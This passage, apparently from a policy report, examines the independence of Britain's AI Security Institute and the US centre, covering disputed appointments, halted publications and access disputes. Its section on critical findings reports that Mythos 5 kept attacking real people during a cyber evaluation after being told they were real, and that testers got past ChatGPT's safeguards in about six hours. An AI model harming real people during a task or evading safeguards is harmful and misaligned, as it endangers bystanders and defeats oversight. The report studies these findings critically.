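Christiano's arrival at the US centre also caused one of the few public disputes over an appointment at an AI safety institute. The year before, journalists in Britain had objected to him and three other people at AISI's predecessor. In Washington, members of Congress challenged a planned research award that reportedly involved RAND, and in April 2026 the Trump administration dropped its choice for director of the US centre within days. The objectors worried about who had paid these people, what they believed or where their loyalties lay, but none accused anyone of changing a test result.

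### Advisers to Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

In 2023 The Citizens, a non-profit journalism group, investigated the backgrounds of the Taskforce's members and published its findings in the Byline Times article *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. It feared that private interests would have too much influence on the Taskforce. It also thought the Taskforce was wrong to focus on the dangers of future models, because that focus suited technology companies that would rather not discuss the harm their products were already doing.

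Much of the criticism concerned effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by how much good it expects them to do. Many of its supporters give high priority to preventing catastrophes from AI. The movement's reputation had suffered badly after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of its best-known donors.

| Person | Ties that The Citizens objected to |
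|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | The DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First, a company he co-founded |
| Yoshua Bengio | Google had given $10m since 2016, in three grants, to Mila, the institute he founded |
| David Krueger | About $2.3m from effective altruist bodies; help in getting a further $2.4m for Mila from Open Philanthropy |
| Paul Christiano | Past work at OpenAI; advice to Open Philanthropy; a seat on the board of Ought, a group that received $5m from an FTX fund |

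These ties would push the Taskforce in different directions. Someone who wanted to please Google might test its models leniently, while someone who feared an AI catastrophe might test them more strictly than anyone else. The Citizens connected the two by arguing that companies benefit from talk of catastrophe, since it distracts from present harms and could lead to rules that keep out smaller competitors. That might be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because either lenient or strict testing of Google's models would fit it.

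Google's money went to Mila, a large research centre, and The Citizens didn't show that Bengio had gained personally. It said Krueger had received $2.3m "personally" but didn't explain what the money was for. Academics usually spend grants of that size on students and equipment rather than taking them as income, though a researcher who needs the next grant still has a reason to keep the funder happy.

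The Citizens had stronger grounds for concern in Christiano's case. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30m to OpenAI, where he worked. At the time he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center, one of the Taskforce's partners. The 2017 grant was mainly a problem for Open Philanthropy, since the Taskforce didn't exist yet, but it shows how closely these people were connected.

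The Citizens asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. This was probably The Citizens' best question, because it could be answered yes or no and the Taskforce was preparing to test models like OpenAI's. The department didn't reply. It also didn't explain how its conflict-of-interest policy would apply to advisers in practice, although the government had explicitly required Ian Hogarth, the chair, to deal with his own conflicts.

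The article had no obvious effect, and the same board went on to advise AISI. The prediction that present harms would get less attention was partly right, since ministers removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025. But a different government had chosen the advisers, so this is poor evidence that the advisers' beliefs caused the change.

The timing also counts against blaming the board for the Taskforce's interest in extreme risks. A government white paper in March 2023 mentioned existential risk only in passing, as "high impact, low probability". Ministers had announced both the Taskforce and the summit by June, and they named the board only in September. Some members may have persuaded officials informally before then, but the government had already changed course before it appointed them.

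### The planned NIST awards and RAND

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US centre's parent body. They were the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they were concerned the new institute might fund outside organisations without any guarantee that the research would be transparent.

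Politico's report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, explained what had prompted the letter. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for Lucas, gave this sequence of events:

- On 2 November, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, NIST staff told the committee's staff that the agency meant to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. There was no apparent competition and no public notice.
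- On 17 November, NIST held a public session about the new institute and didn't mention the awards.
- On 11 December, NIST briefed congressional staff and again didn't mention them.

The letter didn't name either group. Politico identified one as RAND, citing two anonymous sources: an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company. The lawmakers' footnotes partly support this, since they cite a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work that hadn't gone through academic peer review. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and RAND didn't answer Politico's questions about a partnership.

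The complaint about procedure is therefore much better documented than the complaint about RAND. A named official gave dates for the first, and NIST doesn't seem to have disputed them. The second depends partly on an employee of a technology company, who may still be right, but the company might have reasons to discredit a think tank that wanted closer oversight of AI.

Apart from the secrecy, RAND was also an awkward choice because its senior staff had contributed extensively to the executive order that directed NIST to set up the institute. RAND would therefore have been paid to carry out a task it had helped to write. Politico linked its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and one of its senior scientists, Jeff Alstott, to effective altruism, and RAND had taken large grants from Open Philanthropy that year. The policy professional complained that researchers who worry about existential risk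 have "no benchmarks", which matters at an agency whose main job is measurement.

The lawmakers also wrote, more generally, that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and offer no evidence for their claims. They wanted NIST to hold such groups to the standards it applied to other federally funded science. This was a fair demand, though peer review can take many months, the executive order had set NIST short deadlines, and research on biological weapons sometimes requires secrecy. RAND might well have won an open competition, but holding one would have dealt with much of the problem, because other groups could have applied and NIST would have had to explain its choice.

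A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was exploring "a competitive process" and had made no decisions, but wouldn't discuss the briefing of 2 November. Another spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that NIST had received the letter and would reply through "the appropriate channels", according to a WIRED article that AIPressRoom reposted. NIST doesn't appear to have published a reply. On 19 December it asked the public for advice on how to evaluate AI models, but it is unclear whether the letter prompted this.

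It is also unclear whether RAND ever received an award. VentureBeat was still calling it a "potential grant" three months later. The lawmakers were not trying to get rid of the institute. Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who signed the letter, was calling for Congress to make the US centre permanent in 2026.

### Paul Christiano and the reported staff revolt

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign because the Commerce Department was about to give Paul Christiano a senior job at the new AI safety institute. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should be a moral priority) would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also objected to how he was hired. One source claimed that the department had rushed him through the process without anybody knowing, and the choice reportedly came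 directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

VentureBeat attributed its report of a staff "revolt" at NIST to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it didn't name. It didn't say how many people had threatened to leave, or whether any of the sources worked at NIST. Some readers suspected that none did, since the article would probably have mentioned it. Others replied that employees afraid of being caught might have asked the reporter to leave it out. Both explanations are plausible. Whether "revolt" was an exaggeration depends on whether the sources were two unhappy scientists talking about themselves or were describing a whole division.

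Other journalists repeated the story with less caution. Within about a week, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described "a mutiny brewing" at NIST. This article relied on the earlier one, though a reader who saw both might have counted them as separate reports of unrest.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, was the only expert named in VentureBeat's article. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work the executive order required, such as testing whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. He thought a quick hire should be celebrated because the order's deadlines were so tight. But he also understood why NIST's scientists were nervous. They were used to carefully measuring things that exist, and the institute was going to measure hypothetical dangers. He hoped Raimondo would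 reconsider the appointment if it drove away the agency's best scientists.

Christiano's qualifications were in AI, not in biology or chemistry. He had a doctorate in computer science and had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He had also worked at the Alignment Research Center, and as a result few people had more experience of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. His expertise made a strong case for hiring him, provided that he worked with weapons specialists.

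Raimondo went ahead in April and named him head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models, particularly for abilities that threatened national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. She announced several other senior appointments at the same time, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, as senior adviser. There seem to have been no reports of resignations in protest.

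Christiano's tie to METR mattered most for evaluations but got less attention than his philosophy. As head of AI safety, he would help decide which testing methods the government used, and METR, which had grown out of his project, was one of the main sources of those methods. Even without a financial interest in METR's work, he could have favoured it because he had helped invent the approach and trusted the people. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have published any recusal arrangement for him covering METR, the Alignment Research Center or OpenAI, though there may have been a private one.

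Christiano stayed at the centre after the change of president. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted him among the strongest technical talent in Washington. The article disclosed that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Christiano once advised. Its praise is therefore not a fully independent answer to people who objected to that network, although many others would probably agree with it.

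In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano* reports that he also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. It isn't clear from Mint's account whether he had already left the US centre. If he hadn't, he would have been working for a body that tests OpenAI's models while helping to oversee OpenAI.

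This is the kind of move that raises the job-prospects concern, but his behaviour fits that concern badly. He announced the appointment with a statement that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", wasn't on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He also said that he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices. An official who had spent two years trying to please OpenAI would be unlikely to say this, unless the company wanted a critic on the committee to make its oversight more credible. The people who reportedly objected to him in 2024 worried that he cared too much about catastrophe, and they were right that it was a major concern of his.

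### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, to run the US centre. He lost the job almost immediately, and there are two accounts of what happened.

The first account came from the Commerce Department and people familiar with its decision. Mitchell reported for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall instead (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and explained only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. In July, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) again described Burns as the administration's initial pick.

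The other account, from the Washington Post, is that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a summary by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Transformer wrote that the White House had removed him four days into the job, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had then declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the dispute had gone to court.

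The two accounts partly overlap. A new director may spend his first four days on onboarding, so one person could honestly describe Burns as removed from the job and another as replaced before he had properly started. The Daily Signal also seems to have struggled to describe his status, since its article originally said that Burns would leave the centre and an editor later changed it. His official start date would show whether he had held the post.

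It wouldn't settle why Burns lost the appointment. The Commerce Department's explanation, "a different direction", gives no reason, so it is compatible with hostility to Anthropic. The Post's version is odd in one respect, because Burns's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Anthropic since December 2024, and the department can hardly have missed that. Perhaps it knew and didn't expect the White House to mind.

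Later reports make the second account look better supported than it is. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary in August to justify the removal. But Khanna (2026) cited the Post and Transformer as evidence, so his letter isn't independent support. The Associated Press wrote in November that the director had been "hired and then fired within days", without giving a reason. It seems more likely than not that Anthropic was why the director was removed, because several outlets have reported it and the department never gave a different reason. However, the public evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources.

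Burns's appointment also raised an ordinary conflict of interest. He would have gone straight from about sixteen months at Anthropic to running a body that tests its models, and he may have owned shares in the company. A president with no grudge against Anthropic could reasonably have asked him to sell any shares and stand aside from decisions about its models. None of these reports mentions such a request, or any objection to his earlier job at OpenAI. This suggests that the White House was concerned about Anthropic in particular, not links to the industry in general, although the OpenAI job would have mattered less because it was older.

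Fall had no known tie to an AI company or an AI governance research group. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then worked for MITRE, a technology research non-profit. Just before he took over the centre, he was advising the deputy commerce secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He had spent much of his career managing research for the government, which made him a politically safer but less specialised choice than Burns.

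Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* noted that the department gave no reason and that Fall couldn't immediately be reached. Axios' *Scoop* reported that, according to a Commerce official, the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but the department had announced him in April as "the next Director" and praised the leadership he would bring. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still hadn't by November.

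Khanna's letter said the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, though an earlier paragraph said Fall had resigned. No evidence seems to have emerged that anyone forced Fall out. If he did leave under pressure, links to Anthropic or effective altruism are unlikely to have been the reason, since he had no reported links to either.

### Money, outlook and political loyalty

| Dispute | Main objection | Best public evidence | Result |
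|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce advisers, 2023 | Money from investors, Google and effective altruist funders | Career and funding records | The board stayed |
| NIST's planned awards, 2023 | No open competition; RAND's funding and outlook | Dates from a named committee spokesperson | NIST considered a competition |
| Christiano, 2024 | Belief in effective altruism; a rushed hiring process | At least two anonymous sources | He got the job |
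| Burns, 2026 | Past work at Anthropic | Press reports and an official statement that gave no reason | He lost the job |

Research groups were central to the dispute over RAND and a large part of the disputes over Christiano. No reporting has linked them to Burns's removal, which was part of a quarrel between the White House and a company. It would therefore be a mistake to count all four disputes as evidence against research groups and institutes sharing staff.

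The results also seem to have depended more on who objected than on how serious the conflict was. A group of journalists got no reply. Objections from NIST staff, if the report about them was accurate, didn't stop the appointment. Six members of Congress, who help oversee NIST and its budget, were at least told that NIST was looking at a competition. The White House, if the Post was right, removed the person it objected to in four days. Burns's tie to Anthropic was more recent than Christiano's to OpenAI but similar in kind, and Christiano kept his job under the same administration.

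An objection to someone's views is also harder to resolve than one about money or procedure. Christiano could have sold any shares he had in OpenAI, and NIST could have advertised its awards. But he couldn't have recused himself from every decision that his beliefs about AI risk might affect, because assessing AI risk was the job. The institute could only have balanced his views by hiring people who disagreed with him. Raimondo may have done some of this, since the senior team she announced included people with quite different backgrounds, though little public evidence shows how much any of them influenced the tests.

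### Appointments that nobody disputes

These cases show that particular ties existed, that people objected to them and that officials often didn't explain themselves. They can't show how common such ties are, because an appointment becomes disputed only if someone knows about it, dislikes it and can get a journalist or politician to listen. Appointments of famous people are more likely to meet those conditions. Tom Reed's move from AISI to GovAI, for example, doesn't seem to have attracted any complaint.

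Christiano had nearly the same ties at both appointments, but his seat on the British board got a few paragraphs in a critical article, while his job in Washington reportedly led to threats of resignation. The reactions differed partly because an adviser has less power than a head of AI safety. But NIST also had many scientists with their own long-standing ideas about good measurement, whereas the British department had only one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. A new institute may have fewer disputes because it hired most of its staff from the same network and has nobody inside to object.

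People outside government may also keep quiet about a questionable appointment, because the field is small and they may want a job at the institute or a grant from the same funder. Journalists have less to lose, but they need documents or sources. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, the founding director of CSET and later the head of RAND, used a little-known law to bring staff into the Biden White House. The staff had ties to a non-profit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest. The newspaper published the story, which used documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, in April 2026, nearly four years after Matheny left the White House in June 2022.

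## What the institutes' published evaluations show about independence

None of these disputes produced evidence of an altered test result, so the published evaluations need checking separately. Signs of dependence could show up in which risks an institute studies, which models it tests, what it publishes, and whether it reports results that are unwelcome to people it relies on. The signs would depend on who had the influence.

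| Where to look | Deference to companies | A research group's outlook | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks studied | Few subjects that embarrass developers | Mostly subjects the groups already work on | Subjects change when ministers do |
| Models tested | Gaps where a company refused access | Mainly the most powerful models | Gaps where a government objected |
| What is published | Companies go unnamed | Little that contradicts the groups' predictions | Reports stop when they become awkward |
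| Unwelcome results | Few serious faults | Few findings that a feared danger is small | Few findings that undermine a policy |

Harsh findings about OpenAI are good evidence that AISI isn't deferring to the company, but they don't show that AISI's staff are free of a research group's assumptions, because those assumptions could also lead to harsh findings.

### Critical findings about named companies

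By May 2026, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. Its testers had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but their source is the government's own annual report.

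The companies' documents partly confirm these accounts. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI. Neither listed any found by the US centre. The centre may have found fewer vulnerabilities, or it may have reported them privately.

AISI's October 2026 report on Anthropic's Mythos 5 is particularly hard to explain as deference. AISI had good reason to avoid offending Anthropic, which had withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI only the month before. In August, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people during one of AISI's cyber evaluations. AISI studied why and found that Mythos 5 kept attacking even after researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. In some cases the model agreed that an attack would be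 harmful and went ahead anyway. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also reports Anthropic's response that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

AISI also had an interest in blaming the model's reasoning, because this drew attention away from its own decision to give the agents internet access. But AISI itself reported the incident and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then tightened its controls before resuming most of its testing.

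In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated cyber-attack. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress had surprised AISI. The result was more awkward for AISI, which had hoped the test would last longer, than for OpenAI, because evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence of the capability that customers pay for. The Mythos 5 report is better evidence that AISI does not defer to developers, because no company wants to advertise a model that ignores warnings.

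AISI's description of the December result also shows how evaluators' outlook could affect a report without anyone changing a number. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models could probably do more than the test revealed. But the simulated network had no human defenders, and the models had none of the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The result may understate what the models can do while overstating the danger to a well-defended company. AISI disclosed these conditions, so readers could judge for themselves, but a more sceptical evaluator might have put them first.

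AISI's directors were equally blunt in their November letter to Andy Burnham. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AI companies may have disliked this, but Burnham found it useful because he was about to seek an international agreement on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* confirms that he asked AISI to publish the letter. A finding that undermined one of his policies would be much better evidence of AISI's independence from ministers.

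### What AISI keeps private

AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders can't tell how the published reports compare with the rest. The unpublished findings might be harsher, and AISI might withhold them because they would help attackers. They might also be less interesting, or a company might have asked for more time to fix a fault. Even a count of unpublished evaluations, with the general reason for withholding each, would help outsiders judge how representative the published ones are.

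Staff can't easily fill the gap, because they are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Mint. The column says that in private they talk about their worries over new AI systems, and that many want more government intervention. An institute that handles trade secrets and weapons research needs some confidentiality, but the column doesn't describe the terms, so it's unclear whether an employee could tell Parliament that a manager had suppressed a result. It also says AISI's technical staff come from AI safety organisations as well as universities and AI companies, which makes their shared worries look a little less like independent agreement.

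Some published results leave out the model's name. For safety reasons, The New York Times withheld the name of the chatbot in the anthrax test. That was sensible while the fault was unfixed, but it also spared the developer some embarrassment. In July 2026, AISI and the US centre jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and 28.5 for "the leading U.S. models". TechInformed's account names the two Chinese models but not the American ones. If the original report did the same, readers could see which Chinese company had the more dangerous model but couldn't compare OpenAI with Google.

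AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which it advertises on its home page, and by October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Joint research could give AISI technical knowledge it would otherwise lack, but it also gives Google another benefit it could withdraw to put pressure on the institute. No public evidence suggests that Google has used the agreement this way, and AISI has reported serious gaps in Gemini.

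### Which harms get attention

A shared outlook should be easiest to see in the subjects an institute chooses to study, because it can affect that choice without anyone falsifying results. AISI concentrates on cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It also studies whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Its home page features its work on political persuasion and on hacking by open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), as well as its partnership with Google DeepMind. Discrimination isn't among these subjects, although a home page is only a small sample of an institute's work.

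Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal research institute, made a similar complaint about the Trump administration, telling the Associated Press that its focus on national security was overshadowing AI's risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He was criticising the president's choice of officials, not the influence of research groups.

In Britain, ministers took bias out of AISI's remit in 2025. The list of subjects AISI evaluates would look the same if research groups had wanted that change, so the list alone can't show who wanted it. AISI's attention to hacking and biological weapons can't show whose influence was stronger either, since ministers and research groups both cared about these subjects.

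Subjects that only one side cared about would be better evidence of influence. The tests for self-copying in AISI's first plan were a possible example. AISI's directors warned Burnham in November that the prospect of AI systems building their successors without human involvement had come much closer, but by then AI companies were saying so too. Because that warning could have come from GovAI, Anthropic or AISI's own tests, it is poor evidence of any one group's influence.

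Political influence is easier to recognise in the US centre's work. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the centre to test whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions and to publish the results "as appropriate". The results later disappeared from the centre's reports without a public explanation, and Khanna complained about their absence in August 2026. There is no sign that a research group was involved in either the instruction or the disappearance of the results.

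### The halt in American publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the US centre to pause public reports on the AI models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story and named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials involved. The pause was meant to last while the government carried out an executive order President Trump had signed the week before. The centre would keep testing models internally.

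The order gave other agencies a large part in testing AI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, because criminals could use a detailed report on models' hacking skills to choose which one to use. But the centre had published such reports before, and a complete halt to publication also withholds findings that would help people protect themselves.

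Ted Budd, a Republican senator, soon asked the White House to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings helped other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes the full letter. In August, Khanna, a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt. Members of both parties therefore objected, and Budd did so before August, when the Associated Press suggested Congress's questions began.

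The centre at first continued to publish some evaluations after it had reportedly been told to stop publishing its reviews. In July it released its assessment of GLM-5.2 (NIST, 2026), and its joint work with AISI appeared in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both concerned Chinese models, so criticism of a foreign competitor was still reaching the public. The original order may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions for reports that suited them.

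The July reports show, however, that an evaluation can be technically honest even when politicians decide whether to release it. The evaluators found that GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to some attacks than other Chinese open-weight models, which did little to help an administration that wanted to discourage the use of Chinese AI. They also cautioned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass even robust safeguards.

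By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, also told the AP that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer contact might bring the centre more attention and money. In the article, neither former official claims that anyone changed a result.

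The president already has authority over the Commerce Department, so the centre was never strictly independent of him. An informal arrangement is still a problem because it may leave no record. If the commerce secretary orders a report withheld, Congress can ask to see the order, but a remark in a phone call is much harder to find. The administration hasn't been open about its formal plans either. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models by early August but didn't publish the contents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to release key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them.

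### The dispute over British access

The same office was involved when AISI lost access to some American models. In September 2026 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

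The White House only made a request, but the companies had good reason to comply. Earlier in the year the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic told AISI that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations. An outsider who didn't know about the request might have concluded that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its August incident report. The company may have had several motives, but the request is enough to explain its decision.

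Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". This appears to be accurate, and the reassurance suited the government, but testing one company's best model doesn't reveal the faults in another's.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days. Politico's story on 24 September and a Telegraph story on 11 October were exactly 17 days apart, so the figure probably measures the gap between news reports. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since before Politico's story, so the interruption was longer for at least that model.

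Later in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Gemini 4 Argon but not the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Cavanaugh and Camilleri drew the same lesson and suggested that AISI do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British companies that evaluate AI. This would make AISI less dependent on American developers but might give it a stake in the success of the companies it helped.

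### Which pressures have changed more

Governments have had the largest documented effects on the institutes' work. British ministers removed a subject from AISI's remit, and American officials stopped reports and delayed tests. Companies come next, because their consent determines which models AISI sees and how much it learns about them. There seems to be no public case of a research group stopping a report, blocking a test or getting a finding softened. The known influence of research groups is mostly on methods, such as the template for safety cases that GovAI and AISI wrote together.

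Part of this difference is probably real, because the White House can give orders and Anthropic can withhold a model, while GovAI has no similar power over AISI. But part of it may be that some kinds of influence are easier to detect. Officials who stop a publication annoy people who may then talk to a journalist. If a team never considers testing for discrimination because nobody on it has worked on the subject, there is no order to leak, and perhaps nobody notices the omission.

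Ties to research groups might help an institute resist the larger pressures. An evaluator who could easily get a job at METR risks less by resigning over a suppressed report than one with no other job prospects. This is speculative, and a non-disclosure agreement could stop the evaluator from explaining the resignation. Still, a rule that made it very hard to return to a research group could leave staff more dependent on ministers or more inclined to join a developer.

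### How to test for an effect

A good test of independence would compare evaluators who have ties to research groups with evaluators who don't. Counting how often each group finds a serious fault wouldn't work well, because AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so both groups might find one every time. Existing reports also make a poor comparison, since the best-connected evaluators may get earlier access, more computing power or more interesting models.

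A better design would randomly assign both kinds of evaluator to the same model, with the same time and equipment. The developer would first weaken some of the model's safeguards and leave others intact, without telling the evaluators which. The organisers would know which safeguards were weakened, so they could distinguish evaluators' skill from their readiness to report problems. The following figures are invented.

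| Evaluators | Weakened safeguards correctly reported | Intact safeguards wrongly reported as weak |
|---|---|---|
| With ties | 80% | 30% |
| Without ties | 60% | 10% |

The evaluators with ties find more of the real faults, so they look more skilled. But they also raise three times as many false alarms. Psychologists use a measure called *d′* to separate the two:

*d′* = z(correct reports) − z(false alarms)

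Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the evaluators with ties, *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.4. For the others it is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. The evaluators with ties are therefore slightly worse at telling a weak safeguard from an intact one, and they find more faults only because they are more willing to call something a fault. An institute might still prefer them if missing a dangerous fault would be much worse than investigating a false alarm.

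If evaluators with ties found more faults without raising more false alarms, that would support the human-capital account and the case for hiring them.

A second experiment could test loyalty. Evaluators would read identical results from a testing method, but half would see their former research group named as its designer and half would see another name. If evaluators with ties to the group rated the method more highly only when they saw the group's name, expertise could not easily explain the difference. The organisers could also show evaluators a result that contradicted the group's published predictions and record who recommended publishing it.

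Neither experiment would show whether an institute studies the right risks. To test that, the organisers could ask both kinds of evaluator to divide next year's testing budget among a list of harms, including discrimination, before anyone discussed the answers. AISI could do this without asking a company for access to a model.

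## Measured effects of personal ties in other kinds of evaluation

No AI safety institute seems to have run experiments on the effects of personal ties, but researchers have measured how such ties affect decisions about medical grants, patents, financial regulation and new drugs. Most of them used ordinary records of who judged whom and what happened afterwards. All of them faced the problem that evaluators with ties often also know more about what they are judging. If a former METR researcher rates METR's testing method highly, they may be favouring old colleagues, or they may know that the method works. To tell these apart, a study needs a way to check whether the judgment was right, or a comparison in which the evaluator's skill stays the same and only the tie changes.

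### Medical researchers judging work like their own

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) is the nearest parallel to a research group's influence, because the tie it measures is a shared subject, not money. It studies scientists who review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. A longer draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), quotes a reviewer from the field of neurotoxicology who described thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

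NIH sends applications to committees of working scientists. A typical committee has 15 to 30 permanent members, who serve for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Li also needed to know how good each application was, including the ones that failed. She could measure this because NIH expects so much preliminary work for its large grants that applicants often publish the research even if they don't get the money. She matched application titles to papers by the same applicants and counted how often other scientists cited those papers. She used only papers that came out too early for the grant to have affected them.

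A scientist whom many reviewers cite is probably better than one whom nobody cites, so a simple comparison would mistake quality for favouritism. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of reviewers had cited. For example, two permanent members might have cited one applicant and two temporary members another. Permanent members have similar scientific qualifications to temporary members but more influence on the committee, so if the first applicant does better, that influence is probably the reason. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* supports this interpretation by showing that applicants in the two situations were of similar quality.

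Li then separated favouritism from knowledge. In simplified form, the idea is to fit an equation like this one:

chance of funding = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × related + *d* × (related × quality)

Quality here means how far an application is above or below average, and "related" is 1 for related applications and 0 for others. If reviewers are biased toward related applicants, *c* is positive, because related applications gain whatever their quality. If reviewers are better informed about related applications, *d* is positive, because the good ones gain and the bad ones lose. Reviewers might also treat related applicants as rivals, which would make *c* negative.

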